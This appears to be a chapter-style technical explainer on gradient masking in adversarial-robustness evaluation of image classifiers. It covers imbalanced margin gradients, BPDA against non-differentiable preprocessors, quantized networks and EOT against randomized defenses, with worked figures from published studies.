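A logit-based loss can misdirect an attack even when the arithmetic is accurate. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms, one that raises the highest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes cases where one term dominates and points the wrong way.

Suppose an input is a single number, and increasing it lowers the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong logit at a rate of 1. The margin loss rises at a rate of 2, so the attack increases the input. If the only adversarial examples are at lower values, where the wrong logit eventually climbs steeply, the attack never finds them. An attack that maximized the wrong logit alone would have decreased the input and reached them.

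To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. They add up the size of the combined gradient over the pixels where the wrong-class term is larger, giving $r_1$, and over those where the correct-class term is larger, giving $r_2$. The gradient imbalance ratio is

$$\text{GIR} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

A ratio of 1 means balance. A high ratio is only a hint, since a defense called MART had a higher ratio than two others that proved much less robust.

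Their Margin Decomposition attack spends its first 20 steps on one term alone, switching terms at each restart, and the remaining 80 on the full margin loss. Some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255 were:

| Defense | PGD | APGD with DLR | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature Scattering | 69.35% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
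| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.22% | 44.70% | 44.45% |

Ma and colleagues count 6 of 17 defenses as affected because their accuracy was more than two points lower under Margin Decomposition than under the best other single untargeted attack. Margin Decomposition used much larger initial steps than their PGD, which may explain part of the gap. AutoAttack, which includes a targeted DLR attack, lowered accuracy further on all four defenses in the table. But DLR isn't always an improvement, since accuracy with standard adversarial training was almost six points higher under DLR than under PGD.

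Label smoothing, which trains a model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, provides the clearest evidence for a cause. Ma and colleagues suspected that it shrinks the gradients of the wrong logits. Adding it to an otherwise undefended network raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but the Margin Decomposition attack still reduced accuracy to 0%. With standard adversarial training, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under Margin Decomposition barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%.

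### A procedure for suspected numerical masking

These steps assume a fixed set of correctly classified images and a fixed budget.

1. **Count exact zeros.** For each image, record whether every gradient component is zero, both at the start and during the attack. Also record the gap between the top two logits.
2. **Rescale the logits.** Divide them by the top-two gap, or try constants such as 10, 100 and 1,000, and rerun the attack. If the hidden units are saturated, lower their gain instead. Always test the resulting images on the original model.
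3. **Raise the precision.** Run the model, input and loss in 64-bit arithmetic, because converting only the loss sends its tiny gradients back into a 32-bit network. This raises the gaps at which the two probabilities round to 1 and 0 from about 17 and 104 to about 37 and 745, so a gap of 98 gives a nonzero gradient but still loses the correct class's term. Rescaling restores both terms.
4. **Change the loss.** Run the margin loss and, with enough classes, DLR and its targeted version. If the margin loss does much worse than attacking one of its terms alone, suspect imbalanced gradients.
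5. **Compare the results.** If rescaling or higher precision removes the zeros and accuracy falls sharply, rounding was hiding adversarial examples. If the zeros disappear and accuracy stays the same, the model may be robust at that budget. If the zeros remain, look for a non-differentiable step.

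## Non-differentiable defenses and the substituted backward pass

Some gradients stay at zero whatever the scale, precision or loss. Rounding, JPEG compression and looking up the closest match in a database all have this effect, because their derivatives are zero or don't exist. Athalye and colleagues call these shattered gradients, and also use the term for steps whose derivative exists but doesn't give the attack a useful direction. Their remedy is BPDA, the substituted backward pass mentioned earlier.

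### Replacing the preprocessor with the identity

Many of these defenses put a preprocessor $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. The designer wants $g$ to remove an adversarial perturbation and otherwise leave the picture alone, which means that $g(x) \approx x$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(f(u))\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

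where $J_g$ is the table of derivatives of the preprocessor's outputs with respect to the pixels. If $g$ rounds, every entry of $J_g$ is zero and wipes out the second factor, which is a perfectly good gradient. Athalye and colleagues replace $J_g$ with the derivative of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u))\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In code, the attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image, and applies that gradient to the original image. In the earlier rounding example, treating rounding as the identity in the backward pass gives the input the slope at the rounded value, about 2.4, which is enough for FGSM to move the input from 0.42 to 0.52.

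The idea predates the defenses it breaks. In 2013, Bengio, Léonard and Courville wrote about training networks whose units make hard, random choices and so also provide no gradient for training. Their straight-through estimator ignores the hard choice in the backward pass, as if the unit had passed its input through unchanged. Athalye and colleagues describe the identity substitution as this estimator applied to building adversarial examples.

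Treating a rounding function $g$ as the identity on the backward pass gives the wrong derivative for each pixel, but it works because the errors roughly cancel over an image with thousands of pixels. Suppose $g$ rounds pixels to levels a distance $s$ apart, and the attacker raises every pixel by a smaller amount $\delta$. If the pixel values are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, a share of about $\delta/s$ of the pixels crosses a threshold and jumps by $s$, while the rest don't change. The average change is then about $\delta$, the same as it would be without $g$.

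For other preprocessors, let $v$ be the classifier's gradient at $g(x)$, and let $J$ describe how $g$ responds on average over a distance as long as the attack's step. A step of $\eta v$ then changes the loss by about

$$\eta\, v^{\top} J v$$

which is positive as long as $g$ lets through some of the change in the direction $v$. A denoiser that shrinks every perturbation by 90% has $J = 0.1\,I$, so the identity gives exactly the right direction and only the size of the effect is smaller. A preprocessor that inverted the colors would have $J = -I$, and every step would lower the loss. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Athalye and colleagues report that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack, because the individual steps are not exactly correct.

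### The general algorithm

BPDA also works on layers inside a network and on layers whose output looks nothing like their input. The attacker first finds a differentiable function $s$, the stand-in, whose output is close to that of the troublesome layer. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Run the defended model on the current image with every real component in place, and store the input to each layer.
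2. Backpropagate from the loss until the calculation reaches the troublesome layer.
3. Multiply by the derivative of $s$ at the stored input, instead of the layer's own derivative.
4. Continue back to the pixels, take a PGD step, and return to the allowed region around the original image.
5. Classify the new image with the real model and keep it if the model gets it wrong.

The method can also help with a layer that has a derivative, if the stand-in gives a more useful one.

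A simpler method is to replace the layer with $s$ in both the forward and backward passes and run an unmodified attack. Athalye and colleagues found this completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which rebuilds each image with a generative model, and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. They don't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that the attack is computed on a different model and must transfer to the original.

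The rounding classifier shows how this can fail. Suppose the input is 0.52 and the correct class is B. Without rounding, the classifier switches to A just below 0.5, so an attack that searches for the smallest change stops at about 0.499. The real classifier rounds 0.499 to 0.5 and still outputs B. If the forward pass had included rounding, the attack would have continued past 0.499 to just below 0.45, where the real classifier switches to A. That change is within a budget of 0.1.

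Replacing the layer with $s$ on both the forward and backward passes also computes the classifier's gradient at $s(x)$ instead of $g(x)$. If the two differ noticeably, the gradient is for an image that the classifier never receives. If $s$ is the identity, the attack is the same as one on the undefended classifier.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed a defense whose output has a different shape from its input, so the identity can't stand in for it. They replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer as the pixel gets brighter. With $l$ levels, position $k$ of the code is

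$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, but not 0.7, so its code is 1111110000.

Thermometer encoding was meant to make networks less linear, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies each pixel value by a weight, so doubling a change to the pixel doubles its effect. With a thermometer code, each brightness level has its own weight, so the layer can learn any step function over those levels. The encoding also shatters the gradient, because a step function's gradient is zero between steps and undefined at them.

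For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

The paper states that $\tau(x)_k = \text{floor}(\hat\tau(x)_k)$, but the formula needs a ceiling instead of a floor. For a pixel of 0.66, the ten values of $\hat\tau(x)$ are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding them up gives 1111110000. Rounding them down gives ten zeros, as it does for every pixel between 0 and 1, because $x - k/l$ never reaches 1. Anyone who copies the printed formula into the forward pass will therefore feed the network all zeros. The error doesn't affect the backward pass, which uses only the slope of $\hat\tau$.

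That slope is 1 at the first six positions and 0 at the last four, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients at the positions that are already on:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}$$

This is a rough guide. At a budget of 0.031, a pixel of 0.66 can move between 0.629 and 0.691, which crosses no threshold, so nothing the attacker does to it matters. A pixel of 0.68 can reach 0.711 and turn on the seventh position, yet the stand-in gives that position no gradient. Suppose that turning it on would raise the loss by 2, while the gradients at the first six positions add up to −1. The attack would darken the pixel, leave the code unchanged and miss the increase. A ramp centered on each threshold and as wide as the attacker's range would avoid the mistake:

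$$s_k(x) = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{x - k/l}{2\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

At 0.68 this version has a slope only at the seventh position, and at 0.66 it has none anywhere.

Thermometer encoding's designers had tested it with Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), an attack they built for its discrete codes. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a network with the encoding and no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce this to 0%, and to 1% at about half that ε, so the encoding alone gave no measurable protection.

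Buckman and colleagues' main claim was that combining the encoding with adversarial training on seven steps of LS-PGA raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. The 50.00% is the earlier record, which happens to match the result for the encoding alone. RobustML, a website that catalogs defenses, lists this one's claimed accuracy as 90% on clean images and 79% at 8/255.

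Adversarial examples built on an ordinary adversarially trained network had already given a warning sign by reducing the defended network's accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with LS-PGA and then cut it to 30% with BPDA (30% is the figure in the conference proceedings; another version of the paper gives 20%). Both figures are well below the 47% they measured for Madry and colleagues' adversarial training without the encoding.

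Adding the encoding therefore made the network less robust, probably because it was trained on weak adversarial examples from LS-PGA, which did little to protect it against stronger ones.

### Image transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of cleaning an image before classification on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One averages the predictions for 30 random crops. It is differentiable but random, so the attacker needs EOT and not BPDA. The other four are harder to differentiate:

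- Bit-depth reduction stores each color value with 3 bits, or eight brightness levels.
- JPEG compression saves and reloads the image at quality 75 out of 100.
- Total variance minimization keeps a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the image from them.
- Image quilting replaces every 5 × 5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from clean training images, and hides the seams.

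Total variance minimization solves an optimization problem for each image. If $M$ is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for the others, the rebuilt image $z$ minimizes

$$\| M \odot (z - x) \|_2 + 0.03 \cdot \text{TV}(z)$$

where TV adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. The first term keeps $z$ close to the surviving pixels and the second keeps it smooth, on the theory that adversarial perturbations are small, local and rough.

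Guo and colleagues treated the missing derivative as a strength. They argued that median filtering is probably a weak defense because an attacker can backpropagate through it, and that a strong transformation should be "non-differentiable and randomized". They also considered it a weakness of adversarial training that the resulting network is differentiable. By this standard, a defense can improve by making its gradients less useful to an attacker, even if it removes no adversarial examples.

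Their toughest test used what they called a gray-box attacker, who has the network and its weights but doesn't know that the defender transforms the image first. These are the accuracies of networks trained on transformed images:

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimization | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.41% | 66.29% | 69.66% |
| FGSM | 49.52% | 31.37% | 39.55% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.89% | 40.99% | 33.22% |
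| DeepFool | 44.92% | 44.69% | 34.54% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.06% | 48.41% | 30.51% |

An attacker who ignores the transformation is in effect replacing it with the identity in both the forward and backward passes. As a result, in the column for total variance minimization, the single-step attack does the most damage and the Carlini–Wagner attack does the least. More careful optimization probably fitted the perturbation to details that the transformation then erased. In another gray-box test, accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew, which is also one of the five warning signs.

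Athalye and colleagues put the transformations back into the forward pass. They replaced bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with the identity in the backward pass, and combined BPDA with EOT for total variance minimization and quilting, which are also random. On 1,000 ImageNet images, accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defense. The attack also made the classifier choose a randomly assigned wrong class every time, which is harder than causing any mistake. They used Inception-v3, whereas Guo and colleagues used ResNet-50, but say that they first reproduced the original results on it. They also report the defense designers' caveat that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

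The size of the perturbation needs care, because the paper gives it in three ways that don't agree. Its summary table lists an L2 distance of 0.005. The text gives a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.05, and a "normalized" L2 perturbation of 0.01 in Guo and colleagues' sense. That last measure divides the length of the change by the length of the image. For an image with $d$ values,

$$\underbrace{\frac{\|x-x'\|_2}{\sqrt d}}_{\text{root mean square}} = \underbrace{\frac{\|x-x'\|_2}{\|x\|_2}}_{\text{normalized}} \times \frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt d}$$

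The last factor is the root-mean-square pixel value, which can't exceed 1 when pixels run from 0 to 1. A normalized perturbation of 0.01 therefore has a root-mean-square size of at most 0.01. The 0.05 in the text would require a root-mean-square pixel value of 5. The table's 0.005 corresponds to a typical pixel value of 0.5, so Athalye and colleagues almost certainly meant that figure. It is a little over one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

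At this size, the strongest of the original defenses had kept over 60% accuracy. Guo and colleagues' table uses a normalized perturbation of 0.06, six times as large, and still shows accuracies between 31% and 50%. Much of the difference between these results and 0% must therefore come from what the attacker knew.

RobustML lists the defense at 70% accuracy for an average normalized perturbation of 0.06, a figure that depends even more on what the attacker knows. It matches the tests in which Guo and colleagues combined several transformations and classified the images with Inception-v4. They built those adversarial images on a plain ResNet-50, so the 70% measures resistance to a transfer attack by someone who knew neither the final network nor the transformations.

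### Choosing a stand-in

The identity adds no computation and is the natural first try for any preprocessor that returns a recognizable version of its input. It doesn't work when the preprocessor changes the input's shape, as thermometer encoding does, and it gives misleading gradients when $g$ moves the content of the image. For example, if a preprocessor shifts the picture by ten pixels, the identity assigns each gradient to a pixel ten places from where it belongs. An attacker can fix this by differentiating the shift and using the identity only for the step that has no derivative.

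A smooth relaxation keeps the form of the original operation and softens its corners, like the ramps for the thermometer code. It suits operations with a known formula, such as thresholds and rounding, but its width has to match the attack. Take a step at 0.7 and a pixel at 0.68, and replace the step with the sigmoid $\sigma((x-0.7)/w)$. The slope at the pixel is

| Width $w$ | Slope at 0.68 |
|---|---|
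| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 10.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 |

At the smallest width, the relaxation is almost identical to the step, so the original problem returns, and an evaluator can spot it from the tiny gradients. A very large width gives a similar slope to pixels that the attacker can move across the step and to pixels that he can't. The gradients are then a normal size, so their size doesn't reveal the fault, but they disagree with the change in loss when a pixel crosses the threshold.

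When the preprocessor $g$ is a long program or a large codec, the attacker can train a network $s$ to imitate it by minimizing $\|s(x) - g(x)\|^2$ over many images. Räber and colleagues successfully used a U-Net as such a substitute against the Hyperprior compressor.

Training a network to match a defense's outputs doesn't guarantee correct derivatives. A network that copies its input would imitate a mild denoiser with very little error, but it would learn nothing about which perturbations the denoiser removes. It helps to train on perturbed images too, including those the attack produces, because these may look unlike anything in the original training set.

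One test works for relaxations, trained networks and the identity alike. The evaluator takes a perturbation $\delta$ about as large as the budget, preferably one from the attack itself, and compares

$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) \quad \text{with} \quad g(x+\delta) - g(x)$$

If the two changes have a cosine similarity near zero, the stand-in is of little use, however closely $s(x)$ matches $g(x)$. For a random preprocessor, both evaluations of $g$ need the same random draw. A transfer attack that beats BPDA on many images also suggests a poor stand-in, as does an attack that succeeds on $f(s(x))$ but not on $f(g(x))$. If the loss stops improving well before the attack succeeds, trying a second stand-in is often a better use of computing time than running another thousand iterations.

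### Quantized networks

The same problem now arises in models that nobody designed as defenses. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on phones and other small devices. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, an analysis of language models on such hardware, write the operation as

$$X_q = \text{clip}\left(\left\lfloor \frac{X}{S} \right\rfloor + Z,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}\right)$$

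where $S$ is the spacing between levels, $Z$ is an offset, and the clipping keeps the result within the available integers. With 4 bits there are only 16 of them. Huang and colleagues warn that this rounding can make a heavily quantized network look resistant to gradient attacks when it isn't. For this they cite earlier work, so their warning is an argument from how quantization works and not a new measurement of masking.

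Quantizing only a network's weights doesn't shatter the gradient with respect to the input. If a unit multiplies its input by 0.37 and quantization changes the weight to 0.4, the slope changes from 0.37 to 0.4 and the gradient remains usable. Quantizing activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, does shatter the gradient, because the rounding then lies on the path between the pixels and the loss. A claim that a "4-bit model" resists PGD means little unless the reader knows whether its weights, activations or both have 4 bits, and how the attack computed gradients through them.

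Huang and colleagues list three ways for attackers to get past the rounding: EOT, black-box optimization, and transfer attacks from a full-precision copy. EOT alone is unlikely to work, because rounding has a gradient of zero on every random draw, so the average is also zero. BPDA addresses this problem more directly. Within the clipping range, converting $X_q$ back to the original scale gives a value within one level of $X$, so the identity is a reasonable substitute in the backward pass.

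Outside that range the real output is constant, so a substitute with zero slope there matches it. But if many activations lie outside the range, the zeros may block most of the gradient. The evaluator should count these activations and, if they are common, try passing the gradient through them as well.

A quantized network is harder for BPDA than a single preprocessor, because every quantized layer needs its own differentiable approximation and the errors compound as the gradient passes back to the input. This is especially difficult when each activation has only one bit. An evaluator can therefore also attack the full-precision copy, which whoever quantized the network usually has. The resulting adversarial examples can be tested on the quantized network and then used as extra starting points for BPDA. Huang and colleagues say that transfer attacks often succeed more against quantized models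 than against dense ones. To diagnose masking, though, the useful comparison is between transfer and direct attacks on the same quantized model.

Nguyen and Guicquero (2025), in *End-to-end fully-binarized network design*, also use a thermometer code, but for efficiency. It encodes images for a network with binary weights and activations, and its thresholds are learned in training. They propose that the encoding could replace the usual conversion of a sensor's analog signal into binary numbers. A robustness test of such a network could reuse the ramps above with each $k/l$ replaced by the learned threshold. The perturbation budget should then apply to the signal before the encoding, since the same number of bit flips would correspond to different changes in brightness at different levels.

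## Randomized defenses and averaging the gradient

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify an image. They may resize it by a random amount, switch off random units in the network, add noise to the weights or pick one of several networks. Even a white-box attacker can't predict these choices.

Let $\theta$ stand for the random choices and $f_\theta$ for the classifier they produce. Ordinary PGD computes the gradient for one draw of $\theta$ and follows it, but the defense classifies the finished image with a different draw. If the part of the gradient specific to one draw is much larger than the part common to all draws, PGD mostly finds changes that fool a classifier the defense won't use again.

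### Attacking the average

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed expectation over transformation (EOT) to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. They 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labeled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They designed it by optimizing the classifier's average output over random poses, lighting and camera noise. A year later, Athalye and colleagues used EOT against randomized defenses, treating the defense's random choices like changes of viewpoint.

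The attacker maximizes the expected loss. If each draw $\theta$ has probability $\pi_\theta$, this is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \sum_\theta \pi_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y) = \sum_\theta \pi_\theta \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

The same holds for the expected output, and for continuous randomness under mild conditions. The attacker estimates the right-hand side with $m$ new draws at every step:

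$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f_{\theta_j}(x), y)$$

The derivation assumes that the probabilities don't depend on the image. If they do, the exact gradient has another term, $\sum_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y)\, \nabla_x \pi_\theta$, which plain averaging leaves out.

The choice of loss also matters when the defender averages the outputs of many draws. Suppose one image gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on nine draws out of ten and $10^{-10}$ on the tenth. Its average cross-entropy is 2.4, but the correct class has an average probability of 0.81, so the defender classifies it correctly. Another image gives the correct class 0.2 and a wrong class 0.8 on every draw. It always fools the defender, but its average cross-entropy is only 1.6. An attacker who maximizes average cross-entropy would therefore prefer the first image, which fails. The attacker can avoid this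 by averaging the outputs before computing the loss. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that this averaged classifier, which is deterministic, is the right target for a fair evaluation.

### The price of a reliable sign

FGSM and PGD need only the sign of each gradient coordinate. If a coordinate has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across draws, and the noise is roughly normal, the average of $m$ samples has the right sign with probability

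$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu \sqrt{m}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives:

| Samples | Sign is right | Share of the possible gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |

The last column assumes that all coordinates are alike. Each right sign then raises the loss by as much as each wrong sign lowers it, so getting 54% of the signs right gives only 8% of the increase that getting them all right would give. A single-step attack with one sample therefore wastes most of its perturbation budget. Halving the noise in the averaged gradient takes four times as many samples.

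### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a defense (SAP) that switches off random units in a network after training. In a layer with activations $h_j$, SAP makes $r$ draws with replacement and picks unit $j$ with probability

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

It sets every unit it never picked to zero. It divides each of the others by its chance of being picked at least once, $1-(1-p_j)^r$, which keeps the activation's average value unchanged.

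Dhillon and colleagues did average gradients, using 100 samples for FGSM and 10 per step for an iterative attack. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under the iterative attack:

| Budget (brightness levels) | Undefended network | SAP, gradients from SAP | SAP, gradients from the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
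| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

Examples built on the undefended network fooled SAP far more often than examples built on SAP itself, which is one of the warning signs described earlier. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to noise and to the computation needed to attack SAP directly. A single backward pass for 512 images took them about 20 seconds on eight GPUs. But their attack was also very short. It moved pixels one brightness level per step, so it took only four steps at the largest perturbation size in the table.

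Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten samples per step, but ran the attack for 500 steps. They first had to fix the backward pass, which divided by numbers close to zero and made the gradients explode. SAP's rescaling probably caused this. For a unit with $p_j = 10^{-9}$ and 1,000 draws, the divisor is about $10^{-6}$, and the derivative divides by the square of that. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1 - 10^{-9}$ rounds to 1, which makes the divisor exactly zero.

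With both changes, accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 (about four brightness levels) and to 0% at ε = 0.031. The designers' attack had left accuracy at 76.7% at the smaller budget.

Those two figures need a correction. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reports that the 2018 re-implementation had accidentally weakened SAP, and that the published averaging attack doesn't work on the correct version. A new attack using BPDA still broke SAP, reducing its accuracy to 0.1%. The averaging attack may have failed because SAP's probabilities depend on the activations, and hence on the image, so averaging omits the extra term in the gradient.

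### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) randomizes the input image and leaves the network unchanged. The defense resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random side length $s$ from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. Each $s$ allows $(332-s)^2$ positions, which gives 12,528 patterns in total.

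They tested attackers who ignored the defense, who used one fixed pattern, and who attacked 21 fixed patterns together. The defended Inception-v3 had these accuracies on images that it had classified correctly without the defense:

| Attack | Defense ignored | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10 brightness levels | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

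FGSM did the most damage in every column, although the comparison isn't entirely fair. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack minimize the L2 change, so they tend to stop just past the decision boundary, where shifting the image slightly can restore the correct label. The Carlini–Wagner attack left 0.6% accuracy on the 21 patterns it had optimized for, compared with 62.9% on random ones.

Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all the patterns but called it "computationally impossible" and wrote that it "may not even converge". EOT avoids processing every pattern at each step by drawing a few new ones, which also stops the attack from fitting itself to a fixed set. Athalye and colleagues used 30 samples per step for 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradients per image, which is enough to visit each pattern more than twice.

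The attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% with a budget of ε = 0.031, which is smaller than the ten brightness levels allowed when the 32.8% was measured. It also made the classifier predict the randomly chosen target class every time.

### Ten out of ten

A randomized classifier may get the same image right on one draw and wrong on the next, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack. For both defenses, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image on all ten draws. Even under this strict rule, random resizing and padding had 0.0% accuracy, and their version of SAP had below 10% accuracy at ε = 0.031.

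If an image fools the model on a share $q$ of draws, it passes this test by fooling the model on all ten draws with probability $q^{10}$. An image that works half the time passes about once in a thousand tries, and one that works 90% of the time passes 35% of the time. The rule thus favors the defender, but passing doesn't prove that an image always works. It gives 95% confidence only that $q$ is above 0.74. Showing with the same confidence that $q$ is above 0.95 requires the image to fool the model on 59 draws in a row.

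A score under this rule isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy. A model that guessed at random among ten classes would appear 65% robust, because that is its chance of being right at least once in ten draws. A defense that scores below 10% on CIFAR-10 has therefore failed badly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, random guessing would score only about 1%.

The rule for counting an attack as successful depends on the situation. If the defender takes a majority vote over many draws, the attacker only has to make a wrong label win the vote. If the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success, an image that fools the model on 30% of draws has a 97% chance of succeeding within ten tries. In every case, the evaluator should score the finished image on new draws, because the attack may have fitted the draws used to create it.

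### More samples or more steps

An attacker who can afford 1,000 gradients might take 1,000 steps with one sample each or 100 steps with ten. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran earlier attacks on five defenses with a single sample per step:

| Defense | Original steps × samples | Success | Steps with one sample | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
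| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| SAP | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector based on added noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The SAP result may be affected by the flaw in the 2018 re-implementation, since Gao and colleagues used the original attack code. K-Winners-Take-All is deterministic, and the attack on it averages over noise added to the input to smooth its jagged loss.

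Using one gradient sample per step works because PGD averages over its steps. Suppose the gradient coordinate from the earlier example keeps the same mean and the pixel never reaches the edge of its budget. After 1,000 steps with one sample each, the pixel has taken on average 80 more steps in the right direction than in the wrong one. After 100 steps with ten samples each, the average surplus is 25. In both cases, the pixel ends up on the correct side of its starting point about 99% of the time. But the attack with ten samples moves the pixel less than a third as far, so it needs larger steps to cover the same distance.

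The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports the same pattern in practice. PGD without averaging did best with small steps, and PGD with averaging needed larger ones. Comparing the two at a single step size can therefore favor either one.

Averaging becomes worthwhile when the defense is noisier. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers that add Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 1,000 gradients in total, the attack reached the target class 40.3% of the time when it took 100 steps and averaged ten gradients at each, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one gradient each.

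Studies disagree on how many samples are enough, and the number can depend on the defense and the perturbation budget. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used ten after finding no significant gain from more. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found a large improvement from one sample to five but little from five to ten, which took much longer to run. For the DRIFT defense, by contrast, Guesmi and Shafique found that going from 10 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by 1.06 points at a budget of 1/255 and by 6.34 points at 8/255.

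An evaluator can start with many small steps and one sample, then try ten samples with larger steps, and keep doubling the number of steps and samples until accuracy stops falling. Finding no benefit from averaging is weak evidence of robustness. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than PGD against its defense and concludes that the standard gradients were reliable. This result makes it unlikely that noise was hindering the attack, but it doesn't rule out a steady gradient that points in the wrong direction.

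### When randomness really helps

Not knowing the random draw does make the attack harder. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied defenses that clean an image with a random generative process. The EOT gradient had a correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for a particular draw, and the paper describes EOT as a transfer attack from the average classifier to a single random one. But gradients from two different draws had a correlation of just 0.08. If each gradient is a common signal plus independent noise, even a perfect average would have a correlation of only about √0.08, or 0.29, with the gradient for a single draw. The 0.17 therefore mostly reflects how unpredictable the defense is. This unpredictability protects against an attacker who gets one try, but the protection shrinks if the attacker can try again.

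Other apparent gains come from a loss of ordinary accuracy. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that looks at a single number, centered on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier outputs the number's sign, and the attacker may shift the number by 1. The defense adds a random amount with a mean and standard deviation of 1. They measure robustness as the share of correct answers that survive the attack. The last column multiplies this by clean accuracy to give robust accuracy in the usual sense:

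| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| With the defense | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| With the defense, boundary readjusted | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |

The defense adds 11 points by their measure, but the classifier is right exactly as often under attack as before. The only change is that some inputs it used to misclassify only under attack are now misclassified without one. A majority vote over enough random draws turns the readjusted classifier back into the undefended one.

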